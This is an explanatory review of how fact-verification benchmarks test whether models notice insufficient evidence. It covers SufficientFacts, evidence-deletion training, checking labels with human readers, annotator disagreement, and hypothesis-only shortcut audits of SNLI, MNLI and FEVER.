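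Replacing words, for instance a name with a pronoun, would also remove information. Atanasova and colleagues decided against it because the new word might itself affect the model's answer, so they could not attribute a changed answer to the missing information alone.

After the deletions, the three models labelled each claim again. Either all three still classed the evidence as sufficient, all three switched to "insufficient", or they disagreed. The researchers took 200 cases of each kind from each of five sources, for a total of 3,000 items. The sources were sentence deletions in FEVER and HoVer, and constituent deletions in FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. However, the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Dataset Card for sufficient_facts*, lists only 2,600 items, with 400 sentence deletions each for FEVER and HoVer instead of 600. Two studies that use SufficientFacts may therefore not be using the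 same items.

HoVer has only two labels, so a model that switches from "supported" to "not supported" is counted as noticing that evidence is missing, even if it read the shortened text as refuting the claim.

Three paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had completed training and passed a nine-item test, then judged each item. Under the instructions, which Hugging Face reproduces, they were to choose "enough" if the missing words were irrelevant or the remaining text repeated the information, and "not enough" otherwise. An item became "insufficient" if most of its annotators chose "not enough", and otherwise kept its original label. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.81, compared with 0.68 for FEVER's labels and 0.63 for HoVer's.

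This high agreement may be partly because the workers saw the missing words in red and only had to decide whether those words mattered. A model has to notice that something is missing without any such marking.

The instructions can also produce a wrong label when the evidence refutes a claim on two grounds. Suppose the claim is that Dana was born in France in 1980, and the evidence is that Dana was born in Spain in 1975. If the program deletes "in Spain", the year still refutes the claim. But a worker who follows the instructions exactly would choose "not enough", because the missing words are relevant and the remaining evidence doesn't repeat them.

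### Where people and models disagreed

The annotators judged 2,225 of the 3,000 items insufficient.

| Models' answers after the deletion | Annotators: insufficient | Annotators: still enough |
|---|---|---|
| All three "enough" | 430 | 570 |
| Models disagree | 823 | 177 |
| All three "insufficient" | 972 | 28 |
| Total | 2,225 | 775 |

When all three models answered "insufficient", they were nearly always right. When all three found the evidence sufficient, people disagreed in 430 of 1,000 cases. These errors were more common after sentence deletions (275 of 400 cases) than after constituent deletions (155 of 600). The models did worst on sentence deletions in HoVer, where people found the evidence insufficient in 156 of 200 cases that all three models had accepted.

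Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble combining facts from several sentences, as HoVer's claims require. Another likely reason is that deleting a whole sentence more often makes the evidence insufficient. Across the dataset, people judged the evidence insufficient after 81 percent of sentence deletions, compared with 69 percent of constituent deletions. A model that overlooks both kinds of deletion equally often will therefore make more errors on sentence deletions.

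Among the constituents, the models were worst at detecting a missing adverb (21 percent accuracy) and best at detecting a missing date (63 percent). Subordinate clauses were the next hardest and numbers the next easiest. The Rutowski example suggests why adverbs are hard, since the evidence without "heavily" still matches nearly every word of the claim, and the difference between revising and heavily revising a screenplay is easy to miss. Dates and numbers may be easier because they give a model something definite to look for in the evidence.

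ALBERT detected missing evidence most often and BERT least often. When the evidence was still sufficient, however, BERT did best and ALBERT worst. Part of ALBERT's advantage may therefore come from a tendency to answer "insufficient" whatever the evidence.

These figures do not estimate how often such failures occur in use, because Atanasova and colleagues chose equal numbers of items for each pattern of model answers, regardless of how common the pattern was. The 430 in 1,000 is the chance that the evidence is insufficient when all three models accept it, not the share of gaps that the models miss. That share depends on how often each pattern occurred before sampling.

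An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a program makes 10,000 random deletions and that people's judgements follow the rates in the table:

| All "enough" | Models disagree | All "insufficient" | Share of real gaps that all three models miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 10 percent |
| 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 67 percent |

Both rows are consistent with the published counts. The selection also leaves out every claim that any of the three models got wrong with the full evidence, so the remaining claims are probably easier than average.

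### Training models to notice a gap

SufficientFacts is only a test set. To get training examples without paying for more labels, Atanasova and colleagues took claims from the training sets and made up to three kinds of variant from the full evidence:

- **Evidence with a part missing.** They used this as an insufficient example only if the two models not in training both answered "insufficient". When training BERT, for instance, they relied on RoBERTa and ALBERT.
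- **Full evidence plus a distractor.** The distractor is the sentence from the same document that shares the most words with the claim. The original label stays the same.
- **The distractor alone.** This counts as insufficient, and should discourage a model from treating shared words as support.

The filter on deletions makes sense because people nearly always agreed when all three models classified the evidence as insufficient. But no one checked the distractors, and some may be enough on their own to support or refute the claim.

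The researchers tried two ways of using the variants. One was to add them to the training data with their labels, which they call counterfactual data augmentation. The other was a contrastive loss, an extra term in the quantity that training tries to make small. A model represents each input as a vector, a list of numbers, and the extra term rewards it for placing similar cases close together:

*L* = −log σ(*s*(*e*, *e*⁺)) − Σₖ log σ(1 − *s*(*e*, *e*ₖ⁻))

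Here *e* is the vector for the full evidence, *e*⁺ the vector for the full evidence plus a distractor, and each *e*ₖ⁻ the vector for an insufficient variant. The function *s* is the cosine similarity of two vectors minus a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as *e* moves closer to *e*⁺ and further from the insufficient variants. The formula in the paper lacks the two minus signs, but minimising that version would move *e* away from *e*⁺ and towards the insufficient variants.

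The table gives macro-F1 on SufficientFacts, multiplied by 100. Each model would have scored 100 on these claims before the deletions, because the researchers kept only claims that all the models had labelled correctly.

| Source | Model | Ordinary training | With contrastive loss | With augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | BERT | 59.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| FEVER | RoBERTa | 59.1 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
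| FEVER | ALBERT | 63.0 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| HoVer | BERT | 58.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| HoVer | RoBERTa | 64.8 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| HoVer | ALBERT | 66.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| VitaminC | BERT | 58.5 | 62.3 | 72.9 |
| VitaminC | RoBERTa | 69.1 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| VitaminC | ALBERT | 66.6 | 68.1 | 75.1 |

Both methods helped every model on every dataset, and augmented data did better in eight of the nine comparisons. The largest gain in the paper's results table is 16.8 points, for BERT on HoVer, although the abstract gives a maximum of 17.8 points and the main text gives 17.2.

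Gains on the original test sets were much smaller. The largest was 2.6 points, for ALBERT on HoVer (the paper's main text gives 3.6), and in six of the nine cases augmented data added less than one point. These test sets include the evidence that annotators selected, so a model has less opportunity to benefit from recognising missing evidence.

### What the training changed

Atanasova and colleagues gave the models the claims alone to see whether their errors on SufficientFacts came from ignoring the evidence. On HoVer, BERT answered "supported" for 36 percent of the items, RoBERTa for 23 percent and ALBERT for 14 percent. On FEVER and VitaminC, the models gave decisive verdicts on fewer than 4 percent. After either kind of retraining, the figure was below 1 percent on all three datasets.

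Reliance on the claim alone may therefore explain part of the failure on HoVer, but apparently little of it on the other two datasets. In FEVER and VitaminC, people found the evidence insufficient in 219 of the 600 cases that all three models had accepted. However, the claim-only test could understate the problem. A blank evidence field is easy to recognise, and a model that answers "insufficient" to a blank may still rely on memory when it has some text to read. Memory seems to explain a few errors that persisted after retraining. For example, RoBERTa still answered "refuted" to the claim "The Times is a website" when given no evidence.

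The researchers also found that in FEVER, a claim and its evidence share on average 69 percent of their words when the claim is supported, 59 percent when it is refuted and 54 percent when the evidence is insufficient. A model can learn from this to label a claim "supported" when it shares many words with the evidence. That would explain BERT's switch on *Unison*, where the shortened evidence still shares the album's title and the words "originally released" with the claim.

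If retraining weakened this habit, the models should start to answer "insufficient" even when the evidence closely resembles the claim. Among the items that models labelled insufficient, average overlap rose after retraining, from 61 to 68 percent on HoVer and from 63 to 65 percent on FEVER. It didn't change on VitaminC, whose paired versions of the evidence may already reduce reliance on overlap. The rise on FEVER is small, and an average cannot show which answers changed because of overlap.

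Some errors remained after both kinds of retraining. One HoVer claim credits a theory in physics to Louis Harold Gray, William Lawrence Bragg and a man knighted in 1920. The shortened evidence shows only that William Henry Bragg was knighted that year. RoBERTa answered "supported" every time, although nothing in the text connects any of the men to the theory.

A separate test replaced the evidence instead of shortening it. For every claim in the original test sets, a program found the evidence belonging to another claim that shared the most words with it. Atanasova and colleagues treated all of these substitutes as insufficient and measured how often the models judged them insufficient too. With ordinary training, accuracy ranged from 70 percent for BERT on VitaminC to 98 percent for ALBERT on HoVer. The largest improvement after retraining on augmented data was 21 points, for RoBERTa on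 HoVer (the main text gives 27). ALBERT, however, fell from 81 to 76 percent on VitaminC.

The VitaminC figures need particular caution because the dataset contains several claims about the same edited sentence. The closest evidence from "another claim" may therefore be a different version of that sentence, or even the same version. Some of this substitute evidence probably settles the claim, and a model that correctly gives a decisive verdict then loses marks.

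A larger doubt about the training method is that both tests resemble the examples that the models trained on, so the gains may not extend to insufficient items from other construction families. SufficientFacts uses the same kind of deletion, and the substituted evidence resembles the lone distractors used in training because both come from elsewhere and overlap heavily with the claim. Qiu and colleagues found that placeholder training failed on scientific claims, and the same failure recurred on HoVer. There, a model's F1 for the insufficient label was perfect on placeholders but zero when the evidence was missing a necessary fact.

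As with VitaminC, the length of the evidence may reveal the label. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, point out that a program could call the smaller of two sets of passages insufficient without reading either. They therefore took their deletion items from NeoQA, a dataset of invented news stories with 1 to 120 passages per question. In those items, choosing the larger set identifies the sufficient one 56 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

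Replacing a necessary passage with a related one keeps the number of passages constant, but it can introduce a different cue. When Chen and colleagues replaced passages in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several passages, the new passage usually shared fewer important words with the question. A simple measure of that overlap identified the sufficient set of passages 94 percent of the time.

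Evidence length is a weaker clue to the answer in SufficientFacts than in a test that compares shortened evidence with full evidence, because the 775 sufficient items in SufficientFacts have also lost some words. Length is still a partial clue, since deleting a whole sentence makes the evidence insufficient more often than deleting a phrase does.

### Later use of the dataset and of the method

The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) includes SufficientFacts among its datasets, but direct re-use seems to be rare. In one example, *COMMUNITYNOTES*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether users of the social network X would rate as helpful the explanatory notes that other users attach to misleading posts. They then applied the models to SufficientFacts, counting sufficient evidence as helpful and insufficient evidence as unhelpful.

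The best of these models had an F1 of 0.808 for the insufficient label. Xing and colleagues interpret this as a sign that judging notes teaches a model something about sufficiency, and the models' most common reason for calling an item unhelpful was that it missed key points. But insufficient items make up 74 percent of SufficientFacts. If the test items had the same mix, a program that always answered "insufficient" would have a precision of 0.74, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.85, which is higher than the F1 of any of the six note-trained models. Models that the team trained on the sufficiency task itself did better, with F1 scores of up to 0.908.

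These are again small BERT-type labelling models. Xing and colleagues also worked with larger language models that write replies, but did not test them on SufficientFacts.

The nearest equivalent for language models is *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a coarser deletion. The researchers ask a model for a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it relies on, then delete those sentences and ask again, for up to four rounds. All the claims are supported or refuted at the start, and a model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the deciding sentences are gone.

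The main measure is the relative fall in accuracy after the first deletion, 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀. Here *a*₀ is accuracy with the full evidence, and *a*₁ is the share of claims that still get the original correct label after the deletion. The ideal fall is 100 percent. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures for FEVER.

| Model | Accuracy with full evidence | Fall after first deletion | Original label kept after first deletion | Original label kept after fourth deletion |
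|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 47% | 27% |

Deng and colleagues attribute these persistent verdicts to facts that the models memorised in training. That is plausible for claims about Wikipedia subjects, but the remaining text may also settle some claims. FEVER's annotators missed some deciding sentences, and GPT-4o-mini cited only 70 percent of the ones they recorded. A model may therefore be right to keep its verdict after the first deletion. This explanation is weaker by the fourth deletion, yet GPT-4o-mini and Llama still gave the original label for many claims.

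SufficientFacts could help researchers tell whether a model is answering from memory or from evidence left in the text, because people have already judged whether the text remaining after each deletion is sufficient. The dataset also includes the original text, so a researcher could give a current language model both versions and count a claim only if the model answers both correctly. The models that Deng and colleagues tested are small or date from 2024, and stronger models may behave differently.

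Like the 2022 study, this one tried deletion as a training method. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on each claim twice, once with the full text and the correct verdict, and once without the deciding sentences and with the answer "not enough information". To reduce the risk of leftover evidence, the team used three other language models to search for further deciding sentences and removed those that most of the models identified. Training increased the fall after the first deletion from 43.8 to 99.1 percent on FEVER, and accuracy with the full evidence from 83.1 to 95.7 percent.

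Ordinary training on the full evidence alone gave slightly higher accuracy, 96.2 percent, but a fall of only 10.8 percent, much worse than before any training. This is probably because the training data contained no insufficient items, so the model learned never to answer "insufficient".

Training with deletions can also make a model less accurate when the evidence is complete. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change that the model had not trained on, the version trained with deletions labelled 74.9 percent of claims correctly with the full evidence, compared with 84.5 percent for the version with ordinary training.

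## Checking the labels with human readers

An item's correct label depends on what the finished text establishes, whatever rule the program used to make it. Suppose a builder tries to create a near miss by pairing the claim that the Mill Street library is open on Sundays with a leaflet about its café. If the leaflet's last line reads "Find us inside the library, open daily", it supports the claim. A deletion also fails when another sentence repeats the missing information. Atanasova and colleagues asked their annotators about the 775 shortened items that still had enough evidence. Of these, 83 repeated the missing information elsewhere, and in the other 692 the missing words had no bearing on the claim.

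Such failures are common enough to affect a score. Annotators rejected 10.8 percent of Qiu and colleagues' near-miss candidates. The same annotators rejected only 3.3 percent of a second batch of 122 items, probably because the evidence in that batch was about a ninth as long and so less likely to contain a stray fact. Items from formal logic also need checking. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports enough errors and ambiguities in two such datasets to compromise the evaluation of language models.

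### A procedure for checking items

The following steps combine the practices of several research teams.

1. State the standard of proof and tell readers to use only the supplied text. Include practice items whose claims are true but unsettled, since readers find it hard to set their own knowledge aside.
2. Test readers before they start and keep checking their work. The team behind AmbiFC, a dataset described below, set a quiz, reviewed each person's first 100 tasks and then checked samples every day.
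3. Have at least two people judge each item independently, without any hint of the expected answer. Qiu and colleagues hid the existing labels, the models' predictions and the construction family.
4. Offer labels for faulty items. Qiu and colleagues used five: insufficient, supported, refuted, ambiguous, and invalid or unreadable.
5. Ask why the evidence falls short. If a reader finds shortened evidence still sufficient, ask whether the missing words were repeated or irrelevant.
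6. Let the readers discuss the items on which they differ and agree on a label, but keep their original votes. Qiu and colleagues had to do this for 14 of 250 items.
7. Correct or remove contaminated items, and report ambiguous ones separately.

The answers to step 5 help identify bad items but are less reliable for sorting good ones. Qiu and colleagues' two annotators independently judged the same 215 items insufficient, but chose the same reason, such as "near miss" or "partial evidence", for only 54.9 percent of them (kappa 0.363). Most of these differences did not affect whether an item counted as hard, so builders can use the reasons to separate hard items from easy ones. Comparisons of models on finer categories are less reliable.

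Two readers are enough for clear items but not for doubtful ones. AmbiFC estimated how often two "neutral" votes would wrongly suggest that everyone would vote neutral. The chance was 0.9 percent across the dataset, but 20.9 percent among items that at least one annotator had flagged as unclear.

Checking every item by hand takes a long time, so *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) used models to choose which items people should read. Four language models judged 1,749 items from 14 fact-verification datasets. When a model disagreed with the recorded label, three model-based judges assessed its reasoning, and people read the item only if all three approved. This left 344 items, each of which took a reader about four minutes. The readers found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 model errors. Most of the doubtful labels were on items marked as unsupported. The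 corrected and unproblematic items became the dataset ClearFacts, and the ambiguous ones became GrayFacts.

This method misses any wrong label that all four models share, so the true number of errors is probably higher. The readers also saw the models' reasoning, which may have swayed them. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* avoided part of this risk because the people correcting its items did not see the answers of the models it later tested.

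### Telling mistakes from disagreement

When two readers choose different labels, one may have made a mistake, or both may have good reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a second round of judgement to separate these cases. Four annotators labelled 500 items from MNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense.

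In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the premise gives only the lowest price. A third chose "entailment" and a fourth chose "contradiction", but both rejected their own reasons in the second round. After that, "neutral" was the only label still supported by an annotator who had chosen it.

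For 188 of the 500 items, at least one label lost the support of every annotator who had chosen it. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement read much like kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped labels that the annotators who chose them later rejected. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted. Part of this rise is automatic, because dropping unpopular labels leaves less to disagree about. The error rate is higher than in ordinary data because the team chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. An average of 1.5 labels per item still survived the annotators' review of their own choices, so careful rereading does not remove all disagreement.

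Annotators found their own mistakes hardest to notice when the label was "neutral". In the second round, they rejected 153 reasons for "neutral", and in 92 of these cases the only objections came from annotators who had not written the reason. A test for insufficient evidence therefore needs other people to review each annotator's work.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the sources of disagreement with a formula borrowed from the theory of measurement:

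*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *Y*ᵢⱼₜ is the label that reader *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t*, and *μ*ⱼ is the true label. The other terms are the item's difficulty (*β*ⱼ), the reader's lasting tendencies (*ρ*ᵢ) and passing influences such as tiredness (*σ*ᵢⱼₜ). A builder can rewrite a difficult item, retrain a reader who is consistently too lenient, and ask a tired reader to look again.

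The formula assumes one true label per item. Chew and colleagues also offer a version in which each reader has their own true label, which suits subjective tasks such as judging whether a post is hateful. For judging whether evidence is insufficient, a single true label is the better starting point if the instructions state a standard of proof, although readers may still interpret the claim differently.

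### True and conflicting neutrals

When annotators split on an item, it may be what Nighojkar and colleagues call a conflicting neutral, with strong reasons for both entailment and contradiction, rather than a true neutral. One SNLI item depends on whether two people who are hugging face the same way. They face opposite ways in an ordinary hug, but the same way if one hugs the other from behind. Annotators disagreed so much that the item has no label in SNLI, and researchers usually leave such items out of training.

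Nighojkar and colleagues wanted to know whether models could learn the distinction. The datasets did not record why people had chosen "neutral", so the team used agreement as a substitute, measured as the share of votes for the most common label. In one test, items with five votes counted as low-agreement if that share was below 0.8. In another, they counted as low-agreement if the vote was not unanimous. The team then trained five small models on SNLI and MNLI with four labels instead of three. One scheme split "neutral" into high and low agreement, two others split "entailment" or "contradiction" in the same way, and the last put every low-agreement item into a single "disagreement" class.

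The "disagreement" class consistently had the lowest F1 scores. This is a good reason not to put all disputed items under one label, but it is weaker evidence for two kinds of neutral, because splitting "entailment" or "contradiction" also worked better than the single class. Votes are also a poor sign of conflict, since an item with three votes for "neutral" and two for "entailment" has low agreement even though nobody voted for "contradiction". Written reasons like those in VariErr would be a better basis for the distinction.

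Averaging judgements hides whether people agreed. For UNLI, a dataset of more than 60,000 SNLI items, people rated how likely each hypothesis was on a slider running from "impossible" to "very likely", and the published score is an average. A score near 0.5 may mean that everyone chose the middle or that people chose opposite ends. The scores also measure how likely a hypothesis is, not whether there is enough evidence to decide it. Two items with the same SNLI votes, four for "neutral" and one for "contradiction", received very different scores. The hypothesis that a singer on a stage is on *American Idol* scored 0.01, while the hypothesis that a boy in a paddling pool is cooling off in summer scored 0.89.

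### AmbiFC: disagreement in fact checking

Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024), in *AMBIFC*, studied disagreement over claims not written to fit the evidence. They turned yes-or-no questions from real searches into 10,722 claims and paired them with passages from 5,210 Wikipedia pages, making 51,369 pairs. Two people first labelled each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral. If either chose supporting or refuting, at least three more people labelled it. Annotators could also flag a supporting or refuting label as "uncertain" or a neutral passage as "relevant".

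Any such flag put a pair in the "uncertain" subset, which has 26,680 pairs. Alpha was 0.206 there and 0.815 among the remaining "certain" pairs. Much of that gap comes from easy passages that two people had quickly marked neutral. A fairer comparison is with the certain pairs that had five or more votes, where alpha was 0.553. Carelessness seems to explain little of the disagreement, since reviewers found departures from the guidelines in only 3.2 percent of the tasks they checked.

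The researchers examined 384 pairs to see which features of language went with low agreement. Three had the strongest links:

- **Vagueness.** The claim is that Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK. The evidence is that they occasionally turn up in circulation there. The verdict depends on whether "can" means "is able to" or "is legally allowed to".
- **Underspecification.** The claim is that you cannot have a skunk as a pet. The evidence is that Britain allows it without a licence, but the claim names no country. Five people chose "refuted", one "supported" and one "neutral".
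- **Probabilistic reasoning.** The claim is that having six wisdom teeth is rare. The evidence is that most adults have four but some have more. Three people chose "supported" and two "neutral".

Stating a standard of proof could settle some of the probabilistic cases, and making the claim more specific would settle many of the others. However, the measured features, including text length and negation, together account for only about 37 percent of the variation in agreement, and one person did nearly all the coding.

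Glockner and colleagues then trained models on soft labels, which record the share of votes for each verdict instead of a single winner. They scored a prediction by its closeness to the votes:

closeness = 1 − ½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *v*ₖ|

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives label *k*, and *v*ₖ is that label's share of the votes. A model that gives "refuted" a probability of 1 for the skunk claim scores 1 − ½(1/7 + 1/7 + 2/7), or 0.71.

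Given whole passages, a model trained on single labels averaged 0.765 on this measure, and one trained on vote shares averaged 0.826. Training on the disputed items also helped. The table compares two models that were trained on vote shares and select evidence sentences before judging the claim.

| Test items | Trained on certain pairs only | Trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.928 | 0.905 |
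| Uncertain | 0.642 | 0.751 |
| All | 0.781 | 0.826 |

Training on every pair made the model better at reproducing disagreement, at a small cost on clear items.

### A single answer or a distribution

The argument for soft labels is that a single label discards valid readings. Majority-style labels would leave out 6.6 percent of the votes on AmbiFC's certain test pairs and 33.1 percent on the uncertain ones. A model could lose marks for an answer that two out of five careful people gave.

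The case against using vote shares as labels is that a test needs a definite answer key. For example, the false support rate is the share of insufficient items that a model labels "supported", so nobody can calculate it without first deciding which items are insufficient. Vote shares from five people are also coarse, since one careless reader moves them by 20 points, and they mix mistakes with real disagreement. They describe the readers, not how strong the evidence is or how sure a model should be. A model might match a 60–40 split without recognising the ambiguity behind it.

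There is an intermediate option, in which the model has to name every label with at least 20 percent of the votes. The wisdom-teeth item shows what each kind of key can measure:

| Answer key | Key for this item | What it can score | Result for a model that is certain of "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | Supported | Accuracy, recall, false support rate | Correct |
| Set of labels | Supported, insufficient | How fully the model lists the accepted readings (F1) | 0.67 |
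| Vote shares | 60% supported, 40% insufficient | Closeness to the readers' votes | 0.60 |

The best way to test whether models guess is probably to give one correct label to each item on which trained readers agree, and to keep the disputed items, with the readers' votes, in a separate set. Glockner and colleagues did much the same, using single labels only for pairs that were certain. Leaving out the disputed items would make the test easier than ordinary fact checking, where many claims are vague.

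### How label errors affect comparisons

Label errors matter most when models have similar scores. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (August 2026) compared nine models and simple baselines on four datasets and examined 40 verdicts that did not match the recorded labels. They classed each mismatch as a model error, a mistake in the label, or a debatable case that the guidelines did not settle. One debatable claim was that a protein "regulates" inflammation, when the evidence showed only that it "modulates" inflammation. The distinction between "refuted" and "not enough information" caused problems in all four datasets.

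The two annotators were language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, not people. They agreed on 72 percent of the cases, with a kappa of 0.55. Both judged that 38 percent of the supposed errors were labelling mistakes or debatable cases. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that label noise alone could explain accuracy gaps smaller than about five points.

The 38 percent is a rough figure. With only 40 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 24 to 53 percent, and two related models may share the same misjudgements. It is also a share of the errors, not of all the labels in the datasets. The five-point threshold is a rule of thumb that the researchers did not calculate, but an invented example shows how such a gap could arise. Suppose 11 labels in a 100-item test are doubtful and two equally good models disagree on all 11 items. If the recorded labels happen to match one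 model eight times and the other three times, the first model leads by five points.

Seo and colleagues' results support the warning. Before they cleaned the data, a small specialised model called MiniCheck led three larger models by 0.7 to 3.7 points of macro-F1. After the cleaning, all three scored higher than MiniCheck. In Usmanova and colleagues' study, a trained language model scored 61.8 percent on ClimateCheck, a dataset of climate claims from social media, and a simple word-count method scored 60.2. By the same rule, this gap is too small to show much about which method is better. Label noise is less likely to explain the 14-point gap between two fact-checking systems, Sanctuary and AIC CTU, on SciFact.

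To compare two models with similar scores, a builder can have people recheck the items on which the models' answers differ, without telling them which model gave which answer. Correcting the label on any other item would change both models' scores equally.

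## Testing whether a model can pass without judging the evidence

Even when every label in a test is correct, a model may be able to guess the labels without comparing the claims with the evidence. If most insufficient items are unusually long or contain the word "because", for example, a model can score well by relying on that cue, which researchers call a shortcut. To find shortcuts, researchers hide something a model should need, such as the evidence or the claim, and check whether it can still predict the labels. They also compare surface features across labels, and test models on kinds of insufficient item that were absent from their training.

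### Hiding the evidence

The oldest of these audits trains a model on the hypotheses or claims alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple program that counts words and word pairs. Without seeing any premises, it labelled 67 percent of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it reached about 53 percent.

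The cues came from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Contradictions often contained "nobody" or "no", and entailments used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses added a detail ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a cause or purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of a neutral sentence described puppies running to catch a stick. Length was also a cue, as half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

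Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into those that fastText had labelled correctly ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). The best of three models given the premises scored 93.4 percent on SNLI's easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The gap somewhat overstates the reliance on cues, because mislabelled items also tend to fall into the hard group. The model made some use of the premises, since 72.7 percent is about twice the chance level.

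Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same audit on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the commonest-label score on six, with the largest gains on SNLI and MNLI, where people had written the hypotheses from scratch. To find give-away words, they calculated

*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) ÷ count(*w*)

where count(*w*) is the number of times word *w* occurs in the hypotheses, and count(*w*, *l*) is the number of times it occurs in those with label *l*. In SNLI, the value was 1.00 for "Nobody" and contradiction, and 0.93 for "tall" and neutral. A high value does little harm if the word is rare, so a builder should look at its frequency as well.

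Some of these successes came from knowledge of the world. In one of the ten datasets, for example, the task is to decide whether a participant in an event was sentient, and a model can learn that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from accidents of wording. The distinction matters less for a test of insufficient evidence, because in both cases the model answered without the evidence.

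The hypothesis-only score is a more informative baseline than chance. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained the same small model on SNLI twice, and it scored 89.4 percent with the premises and 61.6 percent without them.

### FEVER and its symmetric test set

FEVER has the same weakness. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone. It labelled 61.7 percent correctly, compared with 33.3 percent by chance and 69.7 percent for a leading system of the time that used evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5 percent without evidence and 88.9 percent with it.

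Refuted claims were the easiest to spot. Many contained "did not", "yet to" or "refused to", because annotators had made false claims by negating true ones. Insufficient claims had weaker cues. The phrase most associated with them, "worked with", appeared with that label only 40 percent of the time in the training data. Schuster and colleagues estimate that give-away phrases potentially affect 16 percent of insufficient claims, about half the share for either other label. The evidence that researchers add to insufficient claims in FEVER may therefore be a bigger source of shortcuts than the claims themselves.

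To remove the cues in the claims, the team wrote a mirror image of each selected pair by hand and then crossed the two:

| Claim | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

This is the same crossing as in the library example, with "refuted" in place of "insufficient". The finished set, FEVER-Symmetric, has 956 pairs made from 239 originals. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 94 percent of its labels.

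BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 percent on FEVER's supported and refuted items to 58.3 percent on the new pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Two other models also fell below 60 percent. Schuster and colleagues attribute the drops to cues in the training data. Facts BERT learned from Wikipedia may also have lowered its score, because much of the new evidence is false. A model that relies on remembered facts over the text still fails the task, but it needs a different remedy from one that relies on cues.

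Changing the training only partly helped. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight to claims where a give-away phrase appeared with an unexpected label, which raised BERT's accuracy to 61.6 percent. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) combined the main model with a claim-only model during training, so that the main model gained less from the same cues. This added 9.8 points, and *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists the resulting accuracy as 66.25 percent. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models for this purpose, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

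FEVER-Symmetric contains no items with insufficient evidence. Schuster and colleagues left them out because they considered them easy to generate. That is true when the evidence is unrelated to the claim, but not when it nearly settles the claim.

Román Jaimes's newer set has a similar gap. A language model edited SNLI premises so that the label of each hypothesis changed, and a model passes a pair only if it labels both versions correctly. A model that sees only the hypothesis scores zero because it gives both versions the same label. But none of the edited premises has the neutral label, so only a sixth of the items are neutral. The language models that checked the edits also had to make a closed world assumption, so many hypotheses that the premise leaves open count as false.

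### Hypotheses written by language models

Dataset builders now often ask a language model to write test items. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions that SNLI's human writers had received. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses, without the premises, correctly labelled 86 to 96 percent of the machine-written hypotheses, compared with 72 percent of the human-written ones.

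The models repeated words and phrases far more than people did. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses, mostly in contradictions. Mistral relied on "may" and "could" for neutral hypotheses, which contained 98 percent of its uses of each word. All 4,092 of Llama's uses of "Someone" were in neutral hypotheses, probably because the prompt's neutral example contained the word. A classifier with a vocabulary of only ten words could correctly label more than 60 percent of each model's hypotheses.

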